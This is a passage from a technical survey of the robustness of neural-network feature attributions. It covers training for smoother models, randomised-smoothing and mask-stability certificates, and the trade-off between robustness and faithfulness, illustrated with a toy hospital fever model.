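| Penalty on the input gradient's length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

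Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flat minima by minimising the loss at the nearby weights where it is highest. Training with a high learning rate matched the gradient penalty on robustness, came within a percentage point of its accuracy, and took about a quarter of the time. The transformer's final classification layer became unstable at high learning rates, so that layer was trained at a tenth of the rate used for the rest of the model.

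The comparison probably overstates what a developer would gain. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the ordinary network at a conservative learning rate because several competing methods break down at higher ones. The high rate raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, so a developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may already have much of the benefit. The ranking of methods also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet, the high rate lowered sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 and softplus lowered it to 0.08, while the gradient penalty raised it to 0.57.

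Transformers can also be explained by their attention weights, which a layer gives to the patches of an image, but a high learning rate can make these explanations less robust rather than more. Attention weights normally add up to 1, so how far they can move depends on how concentrated they can become. If the weights of two patches can be no more unequal than $(0.6, 0.4)$, swapping them completely changes the weights by a Euclidean distance of 0.28, but at $(0.99, 0.01)$ the distance is 1.39. High learning rates make attention more concentrated. In the transformer with normal attention, they left the sensitivity of the last layer's weights at 0.14 but raised the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, from 0.12 to 0.35.

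Mehrpanah and colleagues then removed the step that makes the attention weights sum to 1. The high learning rate now made attention more robust, but only with one of the activation functions they tried. The altered network also started with a worse sensitivity, 0.47 in the last layer, and it cannot reuse the weights of existing pretrained transformers.

### How failure shows

A penalty on curvature has its minimum at a model with no curvature. Suppose the hospital applies an overwhelming Hessian penalty to the two-feature model, with temperatures spread evenly from 1 degree below normal to 1 degree above. The best linear fit to a symmetric V is flat, so training returns

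$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.5 + 0.5\,x_2.$$

The gradient explanation is now $(0, 0.5)$ for every patient. It is perfectly robust and describes the model exactly, but the model ignores fever. No test that compares the explanation with the model can detect this, because the fault is in the predictions, which have a root-mean-square error of 0.29.

In a real example, Mehrpanah and colleagues swapped softplus into a network after training, and the resulting network had a sensitivity of 0.00 and an accuracy of 10%. Milder cases are harder to notice, since average accuracy can stay high while the model stops using a feature that matters only to a few people. It helps to report the typical gradient length before and after regularisation, and accuracy for groups such as patients with a fever.

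Regularisation can also fail when the model is smooth only at the training inputs. For example, suppose the softplus version has $\beta = 100$ and no patient in the training set is within 0.1 of normal temperature. The Hessian is then close to zero at every training input, so a penalty would have almost nothing to reduce, but the explanation still reverses between the nearest patients on either side of normal temperature.

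When training data are limited, smoothness on the training inputs is less likely to carry over to new inputs. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a high learning rate reduced curvature on the training images of a transformer with the altered attention, but the sensitivity of its attention weights on test images remained hard to control. A low final penalty is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the auditor still has to search for the largest change in the explanation around inputs that the model did not see in training.

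## Certifying an explanation

A certificate covers every input within a stated distance of the original. For large networks, computed Lipschitz constants are too loose to help, but randomised smoothing can still provide a certificate because it only requires running the model on noisy copies of the input. Researchers developed randomised smoothing for predictions and later applied it to explanations.

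### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the original classifier answers A on a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, with $p$ above one half. If the input moves by $\delta$, the whole cloud of copies moves with it, and A's share may fall. To find the largest possible fall, imagine an opponent who can choose where the classifier answers A, as long as A gets a share $p$ around $x$. The opponent should put A where copies of $x$ are most common relative to copies of $x + \delta$. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$.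 The worst classifier therefore answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$ to give A its share. After the move, it is closer by $\|\delta\|$, so A's share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half, so A remains the predicted class, whenever $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that $p$ alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the classifier could have the flat boundary.

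With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one value can change by 82 of the 255 brightness steps if no other value changes. A change spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image can alter each by only 0.0008, about a fifth of a step. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, which change each pixel by up to eight steps, can move an image 38 times the radius.

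Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is too large. This took 110 seconds per image. On ImageNet, they certified a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$, even if all 100,000 copies agree.

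Suppose the hospital software's explanation states only whether a rise in temperature raises or lowers the risk, decided by majority vote over noisy copies. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$, the share voting "raises" is $\Phi(0.1/\sigma)$. With this exact share, the certified radius is 0.1 at every noise level, which equals the distance to the kink. With 100 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$, about 84 vote "raises", the lower limit on $p$ is about 0.70, and the radius falls to 0.05. With $\sigma = 1$, only 54% vote "raises", and 100 copies are too few to certify anything.

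### Certifying the top-ranked pixels

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended the argument from votes to any score between 0 and 1. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average score over noisy copies of $x$, then $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$. When the input moves by at most $\rho$, a high-scoring pixel can therefore fall by $\rho/\sigma$ on this transformed scale while a low-scoring one rises by $\rho/\sigma$. Two pixels with average scores $a$ and $b$ keep their order if

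$$\Phi^{-1}(a) - \Phi^{-1}(b) \ge \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}.$$

For scores of 0.9 and 0.6 with $\sigma = 0.2$, the order holds up to a distance of about 0.10.

Levine and colleagues use this to certify how many of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$. At least $i$ of them stay if the $i$-th and $(2K - i)$-th largest scores are far enough apart to satisfy the inequality. If fewer than $i$ stayed, at least $K - i + 1$ new pixels would have entered from below rank $K$, so at least one would have come from below rank $2K - i$. But the original top $i$ pixels all still outrank that pixel, so they must all be in the top $K$, which is a contradiction.

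The certificate needs scores between 0 and 1, so Levine and colleagues first tried dividing absolute gradients by the largest one. This gave vacuous bounds. With the usual 50 samples, the allowance for sampling error in a 224-by-224 colour image is 0.395 for each score, so two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79. Using 8,192 samples cuts the allowance to 0.031, but the bounds were still poor. Clipping the top 1% of values made them much better, probably because a few very large gradients had been pushing the other scores together near zero.

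Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, replaces the gradient sizes with scores of 0 or 1. In each noisy copy, a chosen share of the pixels (those with the largest absolute gradients) score 1 and the rest score 0. A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it scored 1. On 64 ImageNet photographs, this gave informative bounds only for small changes. The main results use $\rho = 0.03$, enough to move about 58 of an image's 150,528 values by one brightness step each.

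The guarantee also compares the map that the user computed with the exact average at the neighbouring input, not with a second sampled map.

Taking absolute values hides the reversal at the kink here as well. In the two-feature model, if each copy marks the feature with the larger absolute slope, temperature scores 1 for every patient and the ranking is certified at any distance. If signed slopes are used instead, the ranking for the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ is certified only up to a distance of 0.1, where the reversal occurs.

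Other methods also certify the top-ranked pixels. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) uses a tool from data privacy to obtain a significantly tighter bound than Sparsified SmoothGrad. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound on the robustness of the top pixels in class activation maps, which locate the regions of a late layer that support a class.

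One can also certify the original gradient map without smoothing. Levine and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that computes a distance within which no unit of a ReLU network switches on or off, so the gradient stays constant. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ this distance is again 0.1, but it is usually much smaller in a large network.

### Certifying each pixel

An overlap of 80% does not tell a doctor which pixels make up the 80%. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give each pixel its own certificate. The procedure works with any attribution method:

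1. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise, using $\sigma = 0.15$.
2. Compute an attribution for each copy.
3. In each attribution, label the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". The map now has the form of a segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class.
4. For each pixel, test whether one label has a probability above a threshold $\tau = 0.75$. If so, certify that label, and otherwise abstain.

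The certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$, and it applies to all certified pixels at once.

The theorem as printed is slightly too strong. It states that a certified pixel gets the same certified label at every input within the radius, but the proof shows only that the majority label stays the same. A certified label can therefore become an abstention within the radius, but never the opposite label. For example, in the two-feature model with signed gradients and $K = 50$, temperature counts as "important" when it has the larger slope. At $(0.11, 0)$, 77% of the noisy copies give it that label, which is enough to certify it. At $(0.05, 0)$, well within the radius, only 63% do, so the same procedure abstains.

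With 100 copies, raising $\tau$ to 0.95 left no certified pixels for any method. Even a unanimous vote would not have certified a pixel, because it would occur 0.6% of the time if the true probability were exactly 0.95, and Anani and colleagues allow an error rate of only 0.1%.

They compared 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images and five networks, using three measures. Certified robustness is the share of pixels that get a label. For localisation, they arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell in the correct quarter, where chance gives 25%. For faithfulness, they deleted the certified important pixels and recorded the fall in the network's confidence. The results for ResNet-18 were as follows:

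| Method and layer | Pixels certified | Localisation | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, input | Highest at this layer | Near perfect at K = 10% | Steepest, with relevance propagation |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, input | Second highest | Near perfect at K = 10% | Steepest, with RISE |
| Integrated Gradients, input | About 0% | Slightly below the plain gradient | – |
| Occlusion, input | Low | Near perfect at K = 10% | – |
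| Grad-CAM, a gradient-weighted class activation map, input | Low | Worse than chance | Smallest |
| Grad-CAM, final layer | Higher than at the input | Near perfect at K = 10% | Steep |
| Gradient and guided backpropagation, final layer | Highest | About chance | Steep |

The final row is a real case of a robust but uninformative explanation. At the last layer, gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that keeps only positive gradients) produce almost the same grid pattern for every image. Noise barely changes this pattern, so nearly every pixel is certified. The deletion test did not detect the problem, probably because removing pixels in a grid damages any image.

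RISE did well on all three measures, and also on a vision transformer, but certifying it takes a lot of computation. Anani and colleagues used 6,000 random masks per attribution, so computing attributions for 100 noisy copies of an input takes 600,000 runs of the model.

The share of certified pixels is misleading when $K$ is small. Suppose an explainer ranks the pixels at random. With $K = 10$, each pixel is "unimportant" in 90% of copies, above the threshold of 75%. Given enough copies, every pixel would therefore be certified at $K = 10$, but none would be at $K = 50$. When $K$ is below 25, a study should count the pixels certified as important separately.

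### Mask stability

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, certify a different property, stability. They treat an explanation as a selection of features and run the model with all other features set to zero. The selection is stable if revealing any further features leaves the predicted class unchanged. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the quarter of image patches that SHAP ranked highest, but adding one more patch changed the prediction to an axolotl.

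Mask stability compares versions of one input with more or fewer features visible, rather than the explanations of neighbouring inputs. Suppose the hospital calls a risk score above 1 "high", and take a patient at $(1.2, 0.4)$ with a score of 1.4. Temperature alone gives 1.2, and revealing the second reading keeps the score high, so the selection {temperature} is stable. The second reading alone gives 0.2, and revealing the temperature changes the prediction to high, so that selection is unstable, and neither result depends on the kink.

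Full stability is hard to check. If an explanation leaves out 48 of 64 patches, there are $2^{48}$ ways to add some of them back. Xue and colleagues therefore certify two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius $r$ means that adding up to $r$ features to the selection does not change the prediction. Decremental stability means that removing up to $r$ unselected features from the complete input does not change the prediction.

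Their method, multiplicative smoothing, replaces the model with an average over random masks. Each feature stays visible with probability $\lambda$ and becomes zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[h(x \odot s)\big], \qquad P(s_i = 1) = \lambda.$$

Here $h$ is the original model, which outputs class probabilities, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. Averaging makes the model Lipschitz in the selection of features. If two selections differ in $m$ features and the same random mask is applied to both, the masked inputs are identical unless the random mask keeps at least one of those $m$ features, which happens with probability at most $\lambda m$. A class probability can change by at most 1, so its average changes by at most $\lambda m$.

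If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two largest class probabilities, adding $r$ features can lower $p_A$ by $\lambda r$ and raise $p_B$ by the same amount. The prediction is safe up to

$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}.$$

With $p_A = 0.8$, $p_B = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1/8$, this gives 2.8, so adding any two features to the selection does not change the prediction. The formula for decremental stability is the same, but it uses probabilities from the complete input.

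The features do not have to be kept or dropped independently, so Xue and colleagues use one random number to determine the whole mask. Their main experiments then have only 64 possible masks. Running the model on all 64 gives the exact average, so the guarantee is deterministic. Adding Gaussian noise to the mask would not work, because it would put back some of the information from features that the explanation leaves out.

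The certificate applies to the smoothed model, whose predictions can differ from the original model's. The patient at $(1.2, 0.4)$ has a high score only when the temperature is visible. With $\lambda = 1/4$, three quarters of the masks hide the temperature, so the smoothed model wrongly predicts "low". For the selection {temperature}, the formula gives a radius of $(0.75 - 0.25)/0.5 = 1$, which covers the only feature left to add, so the hospital would have a certified explanation of a wrong prediction.

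In experiments on ImageNet and tweets, accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, more for ResNet-50 than for a vision transformer or the language model RoBERTa. The certified radii are small because $p_A - p_B$ cannot exceed 1, which limits $r$ to $1/(2\lambda)$, or four of 64 patches at $\lambda = 1/8$. When Xue and colleagues attacked the vision transformer, they often found no change in prediction until the additions covered up to half of the image. The attacks may have missed some changes, so the true radii probably lie between the certified radii and those the attacks suggest.

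### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask how often additions change the prediction, instead of whether any addition can. For a selection $\alpha$, they define the stability rate at radius $r$ as

$$\text{stability rate} = P\big(\text{the predictions on } x \odot \alpha' \text{ and } x \odot \alpha \text{ agree}\big),$$

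where $\alpha'$ is drawn evenly from all selections that contain $\alpha$ and at most $r$ further features. The algorithm draws $N$ such selections, runs the original model on each and reports the share that keep the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average, the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

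This takes 738 runs for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of model size or the number of features.

An auditor needs fewer runs if the prediction stays the same for every sampled selection. After 59 samples with no change, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the additions change the prediction. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, their name for incremental stability, but it does not exclude a rare failure. In their images, an explanation selects 49 of 196 patches and leaves 147. If exactly one of those would change the prediction when added alone, 59 samples at radius 1 would miss it two times out of three. At this radius, the auditor can test all 147 instead.

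Because the draw is even and there are far more ways to add 74 of the 147 patches than to add 100, a typical draw at radius 100 adds only about 74. At radius 10, more than 90% of draws add exactly 10 patches, so the rate gives little information about adding a single patch. Reporting the rate at several radii, including small ones, provides that information, but typical draws at large radii still add only about 74 patches.

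Soft stability does not require smoothing, because the sampling argument works without a Lipschitz constant. A developer can still smooth mildly, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or above, to raise the stability rate. At those values, multiplicative smoothing could certify at most one added feature. To explain why mild smoothing helps, Jin and colleagues write the output as a sum of terms, each present only when a particular set of features is visible. Random masking multiplies the term for a set of $m$ features by $\lambda^m$, the chance that all of them stay visible, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ a three-feature interaction shrinks to an eighth of its size.

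They prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate from $1 - Q/\gamma$ to $1 - \lambda Q/\gamma$, where $Q$ depends on the sizes of the terms and $\gamma$ is how far the output can move before the prediction counts as changed. The theorem keeps $\gamma$ fixed, however, so multiplying every output by $\lambda$ would improve the bound just as much, even though it would change no prediction if the decision threshold were scaled to match. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is. Smoothing generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, and RoBERTa gained more than the vision transformer. Accuracy fell more gradually in the two transformers than in the ResNets.

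Jin and colleagues also compared explanation methods on 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets, with each method selecting the top 25% of features. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all the methods beat a random selection. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. In both settings, the sampling certificates remained informative at radii where multiplicative smoothing could not certify anything.

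### What each certificate covers

| Certificate | Object certified | Perturbation | Type of guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear region (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola) | Original gradient map of a ReLU network | Any change in the input within a Euclidean radius | Deterministic | Everything beyond the region, which may be tiny |
| Randomised smoothing | Prediction of a smoothed model | Same | Probabilistic | The original model and its explanations |
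| Sparsified SmoothGrad | Number of top pixels kept in a smoothed map | Same | Probabilistic | Which pixels stay, and their signs |
| Pixel-level certificate | Majority label of each certified pixel in a smoothed map | Same | Probabilistic | Uncertified pixels, and differences within each label |
| Multiplicative smoothing | Prediction of a smoothed model on selected features | Adding up to r features, or removing up to r unselected ones | Deterministic | The original model, and nearby inputs |
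| Soft stability | Prediction of the original model on selected features | Randomly adding up to r features | Probabilistic | Rare additions that change the prediction, and nearby inputs |

### Explanations that pass automatically

The hospital software that returns $(0, 1)$ for every patient would pass any test that changes the input, because every noisy copy produces the same map. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar classifier that gives the same answer for every input, with 75% of the vote. It gets a certificate at every input but has low accuracy.

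They add that a certificate does not show whether someone has already attacked the input. For explanations, this means that an altered image can also get a certificate, which then guarantees the stability of the altered map. Levine and colleagues' guarantee also works in reverse, so if the alteration was no larger than $\rho$, the clean image's map shares at least the certified number of top pixels with the altered map. But the user cannot tell from the certificate whether the alteration was larger.

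A constant explanation can lack mask stability, because this property depends on the model's predictions. Suppose the software always selects temperature. A patient at $(0.3, 2)$ has a high risk score of 1.3, but temperature alone gives 0.3. Revealing the second reading changes the prediction, so the selection is not mask-stable.

Selecting every feature always passes, as Xue and colleagues point out, because there is nothing left to add. Its stability rate is 1 for the same reason. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$, selecting nothing also passes, because no combination of the two readings brings the risk above 1. A limit on the size of the selection, such as the 25% that Jin and colleagues used, rules out selecting everything. But an arbitrary selection can still pass when almost any mask leaves the prediction unchanged, so a stability rate needs to be compared with that of a random selection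 of the same size.

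## Checking that a robust explanation is still faithful

A constant explanation minimises every measure of sensitivity, so a good sensitivity score does not show that an explanation is useful. A hospital would soon notice if its software returned $(0, 1)$ for everyone, but it is harder to notice when the software mixes that constant with a real explanation. If the mixture is one part gradient explanation to nine parts constant, the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ gets $(0.1, 0.95)$ and the patient at $(-0.1, 0)$ gets $(-0.1, 0.95)$. Within a radius of 0.2, max-sensitivity falls from 2 to 0.2 and the local Lipschitz value from 20 to 2, yet the attributions still differ between patients. Scaling every explanation to length 1 does not reveal the dilution, because max-sensitivity is still only 0.21.

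SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ has a max-sensitivity of 0.16, close to that of the diluted explanation. But SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients, while dilution adds numbers unrelated to the model. Distinguishing the two requires a measure that runs the model.

### Infidelity and its minimiser

The measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed for this is infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

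The tester chooses a random perturbation $I$ and subtracts it from the input. The attribution predicts that the output will fall by $I \cdot \phi(x)$, and it actually falls by $f(x) - f(x - I)$. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$, the perturbation $I = (0.3, 0)$ lowers the temperature to $-0.2$. The gradient explanation predicts that the risk will fall by 0.3, but it rises by 0.1, so this perturbation contributes a squared error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

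Infidelity is quadratic in the scores, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best attribution:

$$\phi^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[I I^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big].$$

This is an ordinary least-squares fit of the output changes to the input changes. Yeh and colleagues show that several existing methods are solutions for particular perturbations. Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the gradient explanation. Setting one feature at a time to zero gives occlusion, and setting random groups of features to zero, with suitable weights, gives SHAP. For occlusion and SHAP, the solution must also be multiplied by the input. Each method is therefore the most faithful when infidelity is measured with the perturbations that produce it.

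The formula requires an invertible matrix, and the matrix is not invertible if the perturbations never vary two features separately. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) describes a lender's model that gives everyone in an ethnic group a low score. Most members of the group have low incomes, so a substitute model that uses only income may match the lender's model closely and make it look unbiased. Infidelity can miss the same bias. If every perturbation changes income and group membership together, attributing the low scores to income can get as good an infidelity result as attributing them to ethnicity.

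With Gaussian perturbations, the minimiser is SmoothGrad. Let $I = \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. Then $\mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and

$$\phi^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,(f(x) - f(x - \sigma Z))\big]}{\sigma} = -\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,f(x - \sigma Z)\big]}{\sigma} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x - \sigma Z)\big].$$

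The term with $f(x)$ disappears because $Z$ has mean zero. The last step is Stein's lemma, which Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues also use to prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree. Since $Z$ and $-Z$ have the same distribution, the result is SmoothGrad with noise level $\sigma$. As before, the model must be Lipschitz.

The infidelity of any other attribution depends only on its distance from this minimiser:

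$$\mathrm{INFD}_\sigma(\phi, x) = \mathrm{INFD}_\sigma(\phi^*, x) + \sigma^2\,\|\phi(x) - \phi^*(x)\|^2.$$

A user who cares about changes of typical size $\sigma$ therefore loses no faithfulness by using SmoothGrad with that noise level, and also gets its Lipschitz guarantee. But the same explanation can misdescribe how the model responds to smaller changes.

### Faithful at one scale

The next table gives the infidelity of several explanations for the patient at $(0.1, 0)$. In the first column of numbers, each reading moves up or down by 0.05, independently of the other. In the other two columns, the perturbations are Gaussian.

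| Explanation | Steps of ±0.05 | Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | Gaussian, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.034 | 1.70 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2: (0.38, 0.5) | 0.0010 | 0.018 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1: (0.08, 0.5) | 0.0021 | 0.022 | 0.85 |
| Always (0, 0.5) | 0.0025 | 0.024 | 0.86 |
| Always (0, 0) | 0.0031 | 0.034 | 1.11 |
| Always (0, 1) | 0.0031 | 0.034 | 1.11 |

The gradient explanation is perfect for small steps, since none of them reaches the kink. For perturbations with a standard deviation of 1, it is worse than an explanation that scores every feature zero. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ is the best of all at that scale, but for small steps it removes only a third of the zero explanation's error. With Gaussian perturbations, the gradient is more faithful than SmoothGrad up to a standard deviation of about 0.135 degrees.

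This is a special case of Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju's 2022 no-free-lunch theorem, under which no explanation method is the best approximation of a model over every neighbourhood. At each level of Gaussian noise, only SmoothGrad's attribution minimises the approximation error, so a single attribution can be best at two levels only if SmoothGrad gives the same result at both. It always does for a linear model, but seldom for a curved one.

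The row of zeros is a useful baseline because its infidelity equals the mean squared change in the output. At a standard deviation of 1, even the best attribution leaves $0.85/1.11$, or 77%, of that change unexplained. Its ranking is also misleading, because smoothing scores temperature (0.08) below the second reading (0.5) even though temperature causes 77% of the mean squared change in risk at this scale. Temperature gets a low score because no single slope can describe a V-shaped relationship. If the lowest possible infidelity is close to that of the row of zeros, an auditor should conclude that a vector of scores is the wrong kind of explanation for this patient.

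A constant explanation can also come close to the minimum infidelity for a single patient. At a standard deviation of 1, always returning $(0, 0.5)$ scores 0.86, against 0.85 for SmoothGrad. For a patient further from normal temperature, at $(2, 0)$, SmoothGrad scores 0.02 because the model is nearly linear there, while the constant scores 0.93. An infidelity test should therefore cover inputs from different parts of the data.

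Robustness carries some information about faithfulness at a coarse scale. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. For example, if we apply the same Gaussian perturbations, with a standard deviation of 1, to the patients at $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$, the gradient's predictions for the two patients differ by a root-mean-square of 2, but the model's responses never differ by more than 0.2. The two root-mean-square errors must therefore add to at least 1.8, so at least one patient has an infidelity of 0.81 or more. Low sensitivity does not similarly imply low infidelity, because a constant explanation has no sensitivity and can have any infidelity.

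### Whether smoothing costs faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues argue that there need not be a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. Moderate smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments, and in theory it does so under certain conditions. As they increased the smoothing, infidelity fell at first and then rose. In the middle column of the table, infidelity likewise falls from 0.034 to 0.018 as the noise level increases to that of the test, then rises to 0.022 as the noise increases further.

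Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model's explanations are already robust. For other models, smoothing makes explanations strictly more robust, but they prove for SmoothGrad that it can also make them less faithful. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support the theory.

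How faithful an explanation is judged to be depends largely on what it is compared with. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (*Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties*, 2024) point out that Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness is equivalent to matching the plain gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. By that measure, the unsmoothed gradient is perfectly faithful, and any smoothing that changes it makes it less faithful.

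A model that is a sum of waves shows why this trade-off is so regular. SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient of a wave with frequency $k$ by $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$, so it shrinks the difference between the explanations of two neighbouring inputs by the same factor. The difference between the smoothed and the original gradient is a fraction $1 - e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$ of the original, which grows with $\sigma$. When both differences are squared and averaged over all inputs, each frequency contributes separately, so on average every increase in noise makes the explanation more robust and moves it further from the gradient.

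The argument does not cover models that grow without limit, and Tadesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad can behave quite differently on those. They measured robustness by the average squared difference between the explanations of inputs on a grid from −5 to 5. In one of their test functions, each feature contributes $x^3$, and the smoothed gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[3(x + \sigma Z)^2\big] = 3x^2 + 3\sigma^2.$$

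For $x^3$, smoothing with noise adds the same amount to every score for every input. This leaves the differences between explanations unchanged, so smoothing reduces faithfulness without improving robustness. For $e^x$, the smoothed gradient is $e^{\sigma^2/2}e^x$. At $\sigma = 1$, every score and every difference between scores is 65% larger, so faithfulness and robustness both get worse.

Tadesse and colleagues therefore propose choosing the scores directly instead of hoping that a noise level will produce the right balance. Their method minimises the squared distance from the gradient plus $\lambda$ times the squared differences between the explanations of similar inputs. For just the two patients at $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$, with temperature scores $w_1$ and $w_2$, this means minimising

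$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 + 1)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1 - w_2)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w_1 = -w_2 = \frac{1}{1 + 2\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the patients' scores equal the gradient, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 0.5 and −0.5. Both scores approach zero as $\lambda$ grows. On most of the test functions, this was the only method that covered the whole range of best compromises between the two properties. The user still has to choose $\lambda$, but its effect on both properties is predictable, while the effect of SmoothGrad's noise level is not always so. The method also still assumes that the plain gradient is the correct explanation.

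### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, start from the observation that many explanations describe a surrogate instead of the model in use. SmoothGrad's surrogate is the blurred model. If $\tilde f$ is the surrogate, the explanation gap is

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx,$$

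where $\mathcal{X}$ is the training data. The plain gradient has no gap. Averaged over patients whose temperatures run evenly from 1 degree below normal to 1 degree above, the gap between the two-feature model and its blurred version is about 0.05 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.44 at $\sigma = 1$.

For many methods nobody can write the surrogate down, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a substitute based on how grainy the explanation looks. They break an attribution map into waves across the image and record how much power it has at each spatial frequency $\omega$. The expected frequency is

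$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $S$ is the power spectrum, scaled to have a total of 1. On a strip of four pixels, the scores $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ complete two cycles and have an expected frequency of 2, while $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ completes one cycle and has an expected frequency of 1. The substitute for the gap is the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of an explanation and of the plain gradient.

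They computed both quantities for 1,000 images of ten classes, using one convolutional network with ReLU and one trained with softplus at $\beta = 0.9$. They do not give absolute units, so only comparisons are meaningful:

| Explanation | ReLU network: expected frequency | ReLU network: gap | Softplus network: expected frequency | Softplus network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
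| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad makes the ReLU network's maps less grainy but has the largest gap. The softplus network's plain gradient is even less grainy and has no gap, since it describes the network that makes the predictions. On networks pretrained on ImageNet, SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 for ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer. Grad-CAM had the largest gap for both.

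Expected frequency is a poor measure of faithfulness because very different maps can share it. Reversing every sign in $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ leaves the expected frequency at 1, so an explanation that got the direction of every effect wrong would have a gap of zero by this measure. Moving a map across the image does not change its expected frequency either. An explanation that highlights the wrong object should not get the same score as one that highlights the right object, though Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance as an advantage. A large difference in expected frequency shows that a method has changed the gradient map, but a small difference is only weak evidence that it has not. The integral that defines the gap detects both sign reversals and shifts, but computing it requires access to the surrogate's gradient.

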